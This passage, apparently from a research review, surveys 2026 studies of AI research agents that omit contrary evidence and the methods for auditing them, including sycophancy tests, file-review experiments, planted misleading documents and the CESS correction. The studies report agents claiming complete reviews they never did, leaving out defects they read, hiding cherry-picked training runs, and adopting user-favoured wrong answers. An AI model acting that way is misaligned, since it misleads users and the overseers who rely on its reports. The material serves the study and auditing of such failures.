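| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 1% → 0% |
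| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | 5% → 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 0% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | None detected | 1% → 1% |
| Opus 5 | None detected | 0% → 0% |

The results exclude the tenth model, Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing. When the user instead believed the right answer, accuracy was 2.0 to 30.5 points higher than when the user stated no belief. Luna gained the most, and its accuracy differed by about 74 points depending on which belief the user stated.

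The last column matters most for omission. Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next lost accuracy mainly because they found or opened the contrary documents less often. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku usually opened them and still gave the user's wrong answer more often than they would have otherwise. These percentages are approximate. To count as giving the user's wrong answer, a response had to be incorrect and mention the wrong author, and a check of 155 responses found 20 wrongly counted.

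Telling the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis had mixed results. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points although it opened contrary documents barely more often, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened contrary documents more often, by 7.0 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A log showing that the agent opened pages from both sides is therefore poor evidence that it weighed both sides fairly.

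*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, tested agents on questions about company filings. The researchers added invented user preferences and past behaviour that pointed away from the correct answer. On the more agentic of the two benchmarks, accuracy fell from 67% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 50% to 12% for Kimi K2 Thinking, while Opus 4.5 stayed at about 65%. The models' answers seldom disclosed this influence. In 79% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.2 did not acknowledge the user's preferences, so a reader couldn't rely on the answer to reveal the problem. But the experiment had no comparison group of users with the opposite preference, and these models are no longer the latest.

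Other studies change something about the user other than a belief. Sharma and Suchdev varied the user's priorities. DRaligned, which they cite, traces how a change in user context affects an agent's information requests, drafts and recommendations. An agent should respond to a change in priorities, so a different report in those settings isn't a sign of bias.

### What DeepTRACE can infer from the report alone

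In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Deep Research, a commercial research agent, why we should ban bottled water, and then why we should not. It gave a predominantly one-sided answer each time, in the direction of the question, which they call sycophantic. But this is a single pair of questions, and each question asked for only one side. The agent also searched separately for each question, so the two reports may rest on different documents.

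DeepTRACE itself is a method for auditing answers at scale. For one-sidedness, Venkit and colleagues used 168 leading questions based on ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. A language model splits each answer into statements and labels each statement as agreeing with the slant of the question, disagreeing with it, or neutral. An answer counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement that agrees and one that disagrees. These are the results from August 2025:

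| System | One-sided answers |
|---|---|
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% |
| YouChat ARI | 0.0% |

Venkit and colleagues describe one-sidedness as uniformly high, but their own table gives 0% for YouChat ARI, which listed about 199 sources per answer. The measure is lenient because a single sentence for the other side is enough to pass. A report could mention one trial in which output fell, ignore the rest, and count as balanced. The measure can also be too harsh, because an answer containing only neutral statements counts as one-sided. That may have inflated Copilot's figure, because only 13.2% of its statements were relevant to the question. Venkit and colleagues compared the model's ratings of confidence and factual support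 with human ratings, but report no such check for the labels that decide whether an answer is one-sided.

The method needs only the question, the answer, its citations and the sources the product lists, so outsiders can use it on commercial products whose logs they can't see. It can show that an answer presents only one side, but not whether the agent read the other side.

An auditor could learn somewhat more by labelling the stance of each listed source and comparing the cited sources with the uncited ones. YouChat Deep Research left about two-thirds of its listed sources uncited, so the comparison is possible there, although the agent may not have opened every source it listed. The comparison would be impossible for GPT-5 Deep Research, because its answers cited every listed source.

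## What studies of agent runs have found about ignored and unreported evidence

When a contrary finding is missing from a report, the agent may never have read it, may have read but ignored it, or may have noticed it and left it out. Leaving out a finding counts as an omission only if the agent read it. Several studies from 2026 compared agents' logs with their final answers and found examples of all three failures, mostly in file reviews, factual questions and machine-learning experiments rather than in literature reports.

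### Files the agents never read

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task came with a fixed set of files and instructions to explain how the agent had scoped its review. The files fit within every model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs.

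Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, even though a file counted as read if just one line unique to it reached the model or one of its subagents. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent's answer was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A program measured which files the agent had read, and a model judge classified the answers.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Disclosed the gap | Misleading share |
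|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
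| Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |

Dividing the work among subagents didn't fix the reporting. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Agents that had to use them were more likely to read every file, but when they missed some, 83% to 100% of their answers were misleading, depending on the model.

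These rates probably overstate the problem for agents in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thoroughness, mostly by testing drafts on Claude Opus, and found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. A web research agent also has no assigned list of pages, so leaving one unread isn't necessarily a fault. But the results show how far an agent's account of what it read can differ from the harness's log.

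### Defects the agents read but didn't report

The same experiment also measured how often agents report important things they have read. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task and recorded in advance which lines an agent would have to read to identify each one. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all of those lines reached the agent, and 1.8% of the time when any were missing.

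Agents failed to report about one in six of the defects they had fully read. None of these defects was too obscure to notice, since a model that reviewed only the relevant files reported every one. A line counted as read even if only a subagent saw it, so some defects may have gone unreported because a subagent didn't pass them on.

Incomplete reading accounts for most of the missed defects. Across all the runs, agents missed 1,702 of 3,420 chances to report a defect. Given the two reporting rates, about 1,360 of these misses occurred when the agent hadn't read all the necessary lines, and about 340 when it had. If research agents behave similarly, an auditor who checks only what the agent read will find about a fifth of what is missing from its reports.

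But an agent could be less likely to report a contrary trial than a planted defect. The user had asked the agent to find problems, so reporting a defect was a success, while a trial in which output fell complicates the answer to the four-day-week question.

### Contradictions the agents ignored

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied contrary evidence more directly by analysing 95 failed runs from two public collections. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a collection of runs in which teams of agents try to answer benchmark questions. Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs web, file and coding agents, produced 29 of these 88 runs. Teams assembled by the CaptainAgent system produced the other 59.

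For each run, an instance of Claude read the whole trajectory, identified the earliest error that led to the failure, and looked for anything that contradicted this error before the failure became visible. It found a contradiction in 68 runs (72%):

| What happened to the contrary evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent received it and no agent mentioned it | 41 |
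| Not accounted for | 1 |

The annotation rules also had a category for evidence that no agent saw, which may cover the remaining run.

The 41 runs are the clearest evidence that agents read contrary information and ignore it. In these runs, the information was in an agent's input, so a failed search or a length limit on the page cannot explain why it was missing from the discussion.

Noticing a problem rarely helped. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. A new plan right after a contrary result therefore doesn't show that the agent took the result into account.

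The sample contains only failed runs, so the figure of 7 out of 68 does not measure how often agents use contrary evidence in general. If an agent notices a contradiction and corrects its mistake, the run may well succeed and never enter the sample. The annotator also knew that each run had failed, and contradictions are easier to spot in hindsight. Wang and colleagues report no human check of the annotator's labels on contrary evidence. They did compare the step it chose as the earliest error with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive in the Who&When runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. Both collections date from 2025, so the runs come from older models.

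In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness, not an agent, produced the final answer. An auditor who compared it with the log would wrongly blame the agent for the answer's omissions.

### Results the agents knew about

In the 19 runs where an agent acknowledged the contradiction and carried on, the agent must have noticed the evidence. In one of them, an agent responsible for verification noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues recorded whether agents acted on the evidence but not whether they disclosed it in the final answer, so some of these answers may have included a caveat.

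A better example of knowing omission comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Owen (2026) presents the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Owen and Bye (2026) explain in a shorter article with the same title that agents had to invent a machine-learning technique that matched the gains from a recent paper the models had never seen. The paper's technique trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of its gains.

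*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they were aware of the selection. Without the selection that fell outside the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

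This kind of selection can make a method seem better when it hasn't improved, because training results vary by chance. Suppose a method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs. The best of 20 runs will score about 53.7 on average, so an agent that reports only that run, and omits the evidence from the other 19, will appear to have gained 3.7 points.

The agents in InnovationEval had produced the unfavourable results themselves, so they are very unlikely to have missed them. An agent that knew it was reporting selectively didn't necessarily mean to mislead, because it could have thought the practice was acceptable. A research agent would be reporting selectively in a similar way if it read five estimates from the same trial and mentioned only the highest.

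### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A report can also contain a number from the agent's records and still omit the correct result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. The agents submitted their code, logs and result files with each follow-up, so the researchers could trace its numbers back to the experiments.

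They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. After they excluded settings and extraction errors, 211 remained:

| Where the number came from | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The result that the paper described | 158 |
| A different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Nowhere in the available files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files but referred to something else. The sample contained too many easily traced numbers, and adjusting for this reduces the share to 81%.

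One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the score of the baseline, the simpler method used for comparison. Other papers presented a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one run as the average of three. Mistakes like these can hide an omission, as in the first paper, where the reader sees a real score but doesn't learn how well the proposed method did.

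An automatic check that only looked for each value somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The four-day-week auditor could make the same mistake. For example, an agent might report that total output fell by 3% in Trial B, when it fell by 3% in Trial A and 5% in Trial B. A program that searched the log only for "3%" could find it and accept the claim. The auditor has to check that the trial, the measure and the value all match.

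These labels show that an agent had a number and attached it to the wrong result, but not whether it did so carelessly or deliberately, or whether the mistakes tended to favour the agent's own method. The benchmark's official judge, itself a model, failed submissions on 5% of its checks for selective reporting, compared with 52% of its checks on whether the paper matched the code. Selective reporting may have been rare, or the judge may have had trouble detecting it.

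### Misleading pages and when they arrive

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* added documents supporting a false conclusion to an agent's search results, rather than looking for documents the agent had dropped. In one example, the added documents described an invented feature of a chemistry program and gave invented statistics on its accuracy. The main tests covered 100 research tasks and two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models.

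Without the added documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. How many did so with them depended heavily on when the documents appeared:

| When the misleading documents appeared | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| In the first search results | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 44.2% |
| At the end of the last search results before writing | 85.5% |

In a separate comparison, a single misleading document led an average of 54.7% of reports to adopt the false conclusion. Adding as many as four more misleading documents made little further difference.

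The researchers had kept a document only if five models with search access all judged it misleading, and three of those models also powered the agents. So a model could reject a claim when asked to check it, yet accept the same claim while writing a report. Adding an instruction to verify important claims reduced adoption in DeerFlow from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

The agents failed here by not checking enough before trusting a page they had read. The experiments don't show how often an agent also had a page that refuted the claim. There may be no page saying that an invented software feature doesn't exist, so many agents may have had no contrary evidence to ignore.

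### What the studies leave unmeasured

None of these five studies measures how often a research agent opens a web page that counts against its conclusion and then leaves the finding out of a literature report. Some of the research-agent studies described earlier come closer, but *DRBench Pro* doesn't record which side the lost material supports, Zhan and colleagues don't trace evidence through to the final report, and Xiao and Yu asked for short answers instead of reports.

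A direct test would have to fill all three gaps. Researchers could prepare questions with real evidence on both sides, and pair each contrary study with a supporting one of similar size, quality and length. They would let the agent search and write a full report, and use the harness's log to confirm which studies reached a model. They could then count how many findings from each side appeared in the report, and check the notes and drafts to see whether the agent had registered the missing ones.

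Until researchers do something like this, the percentages above are poor estimates of how often research reports omit evidence. An operator can't infer from the 72% figure that 72% of its agent's reports ignore contrary evidence, or from the 83.2% figure that a contrary trial has an 83% chance of appearing in a report.

### Possible explanations

Agents may overlook evidence in long inputs. This fits the 41 runs in which no agent mentioned the contradiction, and the planted defects that agents read among many other files but didn't report. It also fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that agents neglect evidence more often when few passages repeat it. But agents also ignore evidence in fairly short runs. Wang and colleagues' sample included 59 CaptainAgent runs, which had a median of nine steps, and about 38 of them contained contrary evidence. Agents acted on such evidence in only seven runs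 in the whole sample, so they failed to act on it in at least 31 of these 38. Inattention also can't explain the 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on.

Agents may also commit to an answer too early. In the Who&When runs, the first error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and it often carried over into later plans. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) similarly reports that agents that worked for six days on questions from two unpublished papers often failed to back out of dead ends.

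Early commitment can't be the whole explanation. In 32 of the 68 runs with contrary evidence, that evidence was already present when the error occurred, so commitment to the error can't explain why the agent first ignored it. The experiments with misleading pages also fit this explanation poorly. An agent that clung to its first answer should be hard to sway just before writing, but the false documents had the most influence at that point. These experiments don't refute the explanation, because the false claim may not have conflicted with anything the agent already believed. The agent may also have had less chance to check the claim, since it had no research steps left.

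Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training might lead agents to report work they didn't do. Training could reward reports that look successful, because a grader that sees only the final answer can't distinguish a complete review from a false claim of one, and may give a lower score to an answer that admits a gap. Alternatively, agents may have trained on tasks so easy that they always did the work they reported, so they never learned the difference between finishing a task and saying they had finished it.

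Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but they cite some evidence for the first. OpenAI said its older model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in this experiment were misleading. Rewards for confident reports would explain why agents don't mention unread files or unfavourable runs, but they explain less well why an agent fails to notice a contradiction.

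Deference to the user matters in some settings but can't explain the results of the file reviews, because those prompts contained no opinion for the agent to agree with. The evidence for deference comes mainly from experiments where the agent is told the user's view, such as Xiao and Yu's. Deference therefore seems to be an additional cause when the user has a view, as the four-day-week user does.

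On this evidence, inattention is the most plausible explanation for findings that never appear in the agent's notes, and rewards for confident reports are the most plausible explanation for findings that appear there but not in the report. More than one cause may be at work in the same run. An auditor with repeated runs of the four-day-week question could look for these patterns:

| Explanation | Pattern to look for |
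|---|---|
| Inattention | Findings from long pages and single sources go missing on both sides of the question. |
| Early commitment | Changing which trial the agent reads first changes which side goes missing. |
| Rewards for confident reports | Notes and drafts contain caveats that the final report lacks, whichever side it takes. |
| Deference to the user | Changing the user's stated belief changes which side goes missing. |

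The effect of training rewards is the hardest to confirm because an outside auditor can't retrain a commercial model with a different grader. Missing caveats could also come from an instruction to keep the report short, so the auditor should check the writing prompt before blaming the model's training.

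## Contrary evidence the agent never opened

Suppose the four-day-week agent had searched only for "benefits of a four-day week" and close variants, and had opened twelve pages that all report higher output. Its report cites all twelve and states nearly every finding. The stance test has no opposing documents to compare, and a fresh writer given the same pages reaches the same conclusion. The run passes every comparison between what the agent opened and what it reported, even if half the trials on the web found that output fell.

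Contrary evidence the agent never read may be a bigger problem than evidence it read and omitted. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, the agents hadn't fully read about four-fifths of the defects they missed. The report misleads the user just as much in either case.

### How early findings steer a search

Xiao and colleagues describe a search as a loop in which each page the agent reads influences what it searches for next, which results it chooses and when it stops. If the agent first reads that a four-day week raised output, it may next search for the reasons, and those results are unlikely to include a trial in which output fell.

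To test this, they ran Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, in pairs. Both runs in a pair had the same question, documents and first query, but the ranking put supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. By the fourth search, the two runs had issued different queries in 63.9% of pairs and selected different sequences of documents in 75.0%. The difference in queries is more informative, because the rankings differed throughout and would have changed which documents were selected even if the queries had stayed the same.

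The model's own guesses partly determine what an agent searches for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared, either the model's reasoning or a retrieved page. Agents mostly searched for support for their own hypotheses instead of following up leads in the pages they had retrieved.

Agents can find it hard to recover from a bad first guess. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labelled failed runs by the earliest error that the agent couldn't undo. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, about 78% of failures began with a poor choice of search direction. On GAIA, a more general test of assistants, only about 6% did, so the problem depends heavily on the type of question. BrowseComp runs that investigated specific candidates but rarely switched between them succeeded only 25% of the time.

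The user's belief can have the same effect. When users stated a wrong belief in Xiao and Yu's experiment, the share of runs whose search results included a contrary document fell by 55.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 41.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell by 9.5 points for Qwen3-Next and changed by no more than two points for the other six models. An auditor who looked only at the pages Luna and Sol opened would miss most of the belief's effect on them.

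Xiao and Yu also tested whether agents persist with an unproductive line of search. They gave nine models either a history of ten unproductive steps or a neutral history of the same length and structure, and recorded whether the model then switched to a more productive strategy. Compared with the neutral history, the unproductive one reduced switching by 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and by 0 to 17.4 points for the others. The results did not detectably change when the history described the wasted work as someone else's rather than the agent's own.

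### Stopping at an easy answer

Agents may also stop when they find a page that states an answer outright. *DRNoise* (July 2026) is a benchmark of 100 questions that an agent must answer by combining several records. In one, the agent must name the supplier that had a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and no late shipments that month. No document states the answer, but two separate sets of records each lead to Brindle Components. A second version of the task adds only one false trade article, which names Orison Fabrication instead.

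Adding a single false document lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that did well without it. These are the figures for one run of all 100 questions with GPT-5.4:

| | Without the false document | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 81 | 12 |
| Average number of searches | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Questions on which the agent retrieved a complete set of records | 45 | 16 |

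The agents had no separate tool for opening pages. Each search returned up to 512 tokens from each of five documents, so the agent had read at least part of every document it retrieved. It retrieved at least one true record for every question. But GPT-5.4 switched from the right answer to the false one on 68 questions, and it had a complete set of records for only 10 of them.

In one of these runs, the agent had to find a code name. Its two searches returned the same five documents: the false one and four true records that were consistent with both the right name and the wrong one. The agent gave the wrong name and stopped. In a run without the false document, it searched four times and answered correctly. An auditor who compared the five documents with the wrong answer would find no contrary evidence that the agent had ignored.

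*DRNoise* also examines two runs with a more ordinary failure, in which the agent gave a false answer that its search results had already refuted. An auditor could find this by comparing the results with the answer.

When GPT-5.4 had every record in its prompt alongside the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. Incomplete searching therefore seems to explain much of the damage caused by the false document, although supplying everything at once also changes the task in other ways.

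*DRNoise* includes a simple model of how a small tendency to stop early adds up. Suppose an agent needs *m* more searches to find the records that refute a false page, and before each one there is a probability *s* that it stops and accepts the page. The chance of a false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m.

If *s* is 0.2 and *m* is 5, this comes to 67%. Raising the agent's search limit doesn't help, because the agent stops before reaching it. *DRNoise* doesn't estimate *s* or *m* for real agents.

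A general instruction to verify the answer and keep searching raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28. An instruction to check summaries against individual records raised it to 67, but whoever wrote that instruction already knew what kind of page would mislead the agent.

### Why more pages from a one-sided search don't help

A user may find a report more convincing because it cites thirty pages instead of ten. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (February 2026), Batista and Griffiths prove that this confidence can be worthless, even for a user who reasons perfectly, if the user doesn't know that a chatbot is choosing its evidence to fit the user's guess.

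Suppose a user thinks a four-day week is as likely to raise output as not. If it does, 80% of pages would report a rise, and if it doesn't, 20% would. An unbiased agent returns pages in the true proportion, while a sycophantic agent returns them in the proportion that the user's guess predicts.

If the user guesses that output rises, the first page supports this 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a supporting page raises the user's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and an opposing page lowers it to 0.2. The average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For a user who guesses the opposite, the average is 0.32. If half of all users guess each way, the average over everyone is

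0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.5,

which is where they started. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general. If *h* is a hypothesis, d₀ the evidence the user starts with and d₁ the evidence the chatbot supplies, then

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

where the average is over the guesses that users might make and the evidence they would then receive.

Each user still becomes more certain. After ten pages, eight of which support the guess, the first user's odds that output rises are 4⁸/4² = 4,096 to 1. The second user is typically just as sure that it doesn't. Neither has learned anything about four-day weeks, because the mix of pages depended only on the user's guess.

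Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had three rounds to work out the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Among people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. Among those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found it, and average confidence rose by 5 points.

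A number puzzle is very different from a literature report, and the chatbot made up its examples, whereas a research agent selects real pages. But a search can produce the same kind of sample. Batista and Griffiths cite earlier work in which people searched for phrases like "caffeine health risks" and got results that matched, without realising that their queries were one-sided.

### Correcting for what the agent didn't open

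An auditor who knows how a sample is biased may be able to correct for it. Pollsters, for example, give more weight to respondents from groups that are less likely to respond. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues proposed a similar method for research agents, called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS).

The method starts from a candidate pool, which is a set of *N* documents fixed in advance as available for the question. Each document has a stance score *Y* from −1 to 1. The auditor wants the average over the whole pool,

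θ* = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N,

but the agent has opened only some of the documents. Their average score is the Opened Mean, which can be far from θ* because early findings influence which documents the agent opens later. CESS combines a prediction for every document in the pool with a correction based on the documents the agent did open:

raw estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

- m̄ is the average predicted score over the pool. A model predicts a score for every document, using only information available before the search.
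- K is the maximum number of rounds. The agent opens one document per round, and the sum covers the rounds that took place.
- Yₜ − mₜ is the error in the prediction for the document the agent opened in round *t*.
- pₜ is the logged probability of choosing that document at that point. If the choice were completely random, pₜ would be 1/N, so N × pₜ would be 1 and the error would have a weight of 1. A document with half that chance of selection gets twice the weight.
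- sₜ is the probability that the search would last until round *t*. If the agent had a 50% chance of stopping before the second round, the error from that round gets twice the weight.

For example, a pool might contain five trials that score 1 and five that score −1, so θ* is 0. The agent always opens two documents and can pick the same one twice. In each round, each supporting trial has a 16% chance of being picked and each opposing trial has a 4% chance. The predicted score is 0.1 for every trial.

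A supporting trial then contributes (1 − 0.1)/(10 × 0.16) ≈ 0.56 to the sum, and an opposing trial contributes (−1 − 0.1)/(10 × 0.04) = −2.75. The possible results are:

| Trials the agent opens | Chance | Opened Mean | Raw estimate | Keeping half the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting | 64% | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| One of each | 32% | 0.00 | −0.99 | −0.45 |
| Two opposing | 4% | −1.00 | −2.65 | −1.00 |
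| Average over many runs | | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

On average, the raw estimate is exactly right and the Opened Mean is badly wrong. But any single raw estimate can be wild, and −2.65 isn't even on the scale. Its average error in this example is 0.85, which is worse than the Opened Mean's 0.68. CESS therefore keeps only a fraction λ of the correction,

m̄ + λ × (raw estimate − m̄),

and cuts off anything beyond −1 or 1. With λ = 0.5, as in the last column, the average error falls to 0.43. The cost is a small bias towards the prediction.

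The raw estimate is right on average only if the log contains the true probabilities of selecting each document and of continuing the search, and every document has some chance of selection in every round. When both conditions hold, poor predictions don't bias the raw estimate, but they do make individual estimates less reliable.

### When some documents are out of reach

If the agent could never have opened part of the pool, no weighting can recover its scores. Xiao and colleagues then give an interval instead of a single number. Let ρ be the share of documents that were unreachable and θ₊ the average score of the rest. The unreachable documents could all score −1 or all score 1, so the average over the pool lies between

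(1 − ρ) × θ₊ − ρ and (1 − ρ) × θ₊ + ρ.

If 20% of the documents are unreachable and the rest average 0.3, the interval is 0.8 × 0.3 ± 0.2, or 0.04 to 0.44. The pool still supports the claim, though perhaps only barely. If half are unreachable, the interval runs from −0.35 to 0.65, and the auditor can't tell which side the evidence favours.

The interval is always 2ρ wide, so it soon becomes too wide to be useful. In one simulation, the search always chose the same documents and could reach only 3.6% of the pool on average. The interval contained the true value in all 16,000 cases, but its average width would have been about 1.93 on a scale 2 wide.

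### How well the correction works

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from MS2, a dataset built from medical systematic reviews. The questions had 3,169 candidate studies in total. Two fairly small language models each made four rounds of searches. A study's score was the probability that it had found a significant increase in the outcome minus the probability that it had found a significant decrease. The score therefore shows the direction of the result, but not its size or whether patients benefited.

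They also tested the method on Open Deep Research, using 36 debatable claims and a set of documents that people had labelled as supporting or undermining the claims. The main results for this agent use its first two document selections in each of 216 runs.

In the table below, "error" is the average distance between an estimate and the pool's true mean. "Order sensitivity" is how much an estimate changes when the search ranks supporting documents first instead of opposing ones. Lower is better for both.

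| Method | MS2: error | MS2: order sensitivity | Open Deep Research: error | Open Deep Research: order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the Opened Mean, CESS reduced error by 9.2% and order sensitivity by 39.4% on MS2. On Open Deep Research, the reductions were 60.1% and 87.2%.

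The larger improvement, on Open Deep Research, came mostly from the prediction alone, which doesn't use anything the agent opened and reduced error by 58%. Correcting for the search added very little. Even with CESS, the estimate fell in the wrong category (positive, negative or neutral) in 31% of runs. The MS2 result is better evidence for the method, because there the prediction alone did much worse than the Opened Mean.

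In a longer test with the same 36 claims and up to ten rounds, a simpler method was also more accurate than CESS, with an error of 0.243 against 0.310. This method moved the Opened Mean three-quarters of the way towards the average from a separate set of questions. However, CESS was less sensitive to document order (0.161 against 0.239). An auditor who wants only the most accurate estimate may not need the selection probabilities.

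### Why the correction can't measure the effect of the search

Xiao and colleagues prove that an auditor can't use CESS to measure how much a search policy biased the evidence, for example by comparing corrected estimates for two different rankings. Suppose the Opened Mean is 0.6 when supporting documents come first and −0.2 when opposing documents do, and the pool's true mean is 0.1. A perfect correction gives 0.1 both times, so the difference between the corrected estimates is zero, even though changing the ranking shifted the Opened Mean by 0.8.

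Measuring the effect of a policy requires running the search with and without it. In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues compared the agent's own choice of documents with a random choice, and its own stopping decisions with a fixed ten rounds. They ran all four combinations three times on each of 200 questions with each of two models, for a total of 4,800 runs. Differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effect of document choice (0.27 for one model and 0.24 for the other).

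The effect of document choice was fairly consistent across repeated runs of the same question, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement. The effect of stopping was not consistent, with a correlation of about 0.10, so a single pair of runs would be weak evidence of whether an agent tends to stop too early on a particular question.

### What stands in the way of using it

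The biggest obstacle is that the method requires a fixed pool of studies, which the open web doesn't provide. If nobody knows how many relevant trials exist, the auditor can't calculate the average over all of them or the share that was out of reach. If the pool is small, the auditor may not need CESS. The MS2 pools had about 16 studies per question, so an auditor could read them all. The method is most useful for a collection that is known but too large to read, such as a company's archive.

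The choice of pool also affects the answer, because ten articles about one successful trial count ten times unless the auditor reduces their weight.

Commercial agents don't reveal how likely they were to select each document. For the test on Open Deep Research, Xiao and colleagues replaced the agent's search tool with one that selected documents with known probabilities. An operator could instead estimate the probabilities. In a simulation, estimates based on visible ranking features worked about as well as the exact values, but a real agent may choose pages for reasons those features don't capture.

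### A cheaper check

Without a pool or probabilities, an auditor can still look for contrary pages that the agent passed over, starting with the log's list of results that the agent never opened.

Agents often leave useful results unopened. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about facts that had changed since the models were trained. Seven model configurations received the same ten search results for each question. They opened no page in 2.6% to 76.0% of searches, depending on the configuration. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

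In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It made one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and said that he was. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

Easier questions might account for some of the difference between answers with and without an opened page. But Walters and colleagues also gave 50 outdated claims about sport to the model gemma-4-31b. It accepted 14 when it had to find the right page in the results, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. It accepted none when the page was already in its prompt.

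Some models, though, give the wrong answer even after opening the correct document. When Xiao and Yu put a misleading document first in the results, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the runs in which it didn't open the correct document and in none of the 58 in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the runs in which it opened the correct document.

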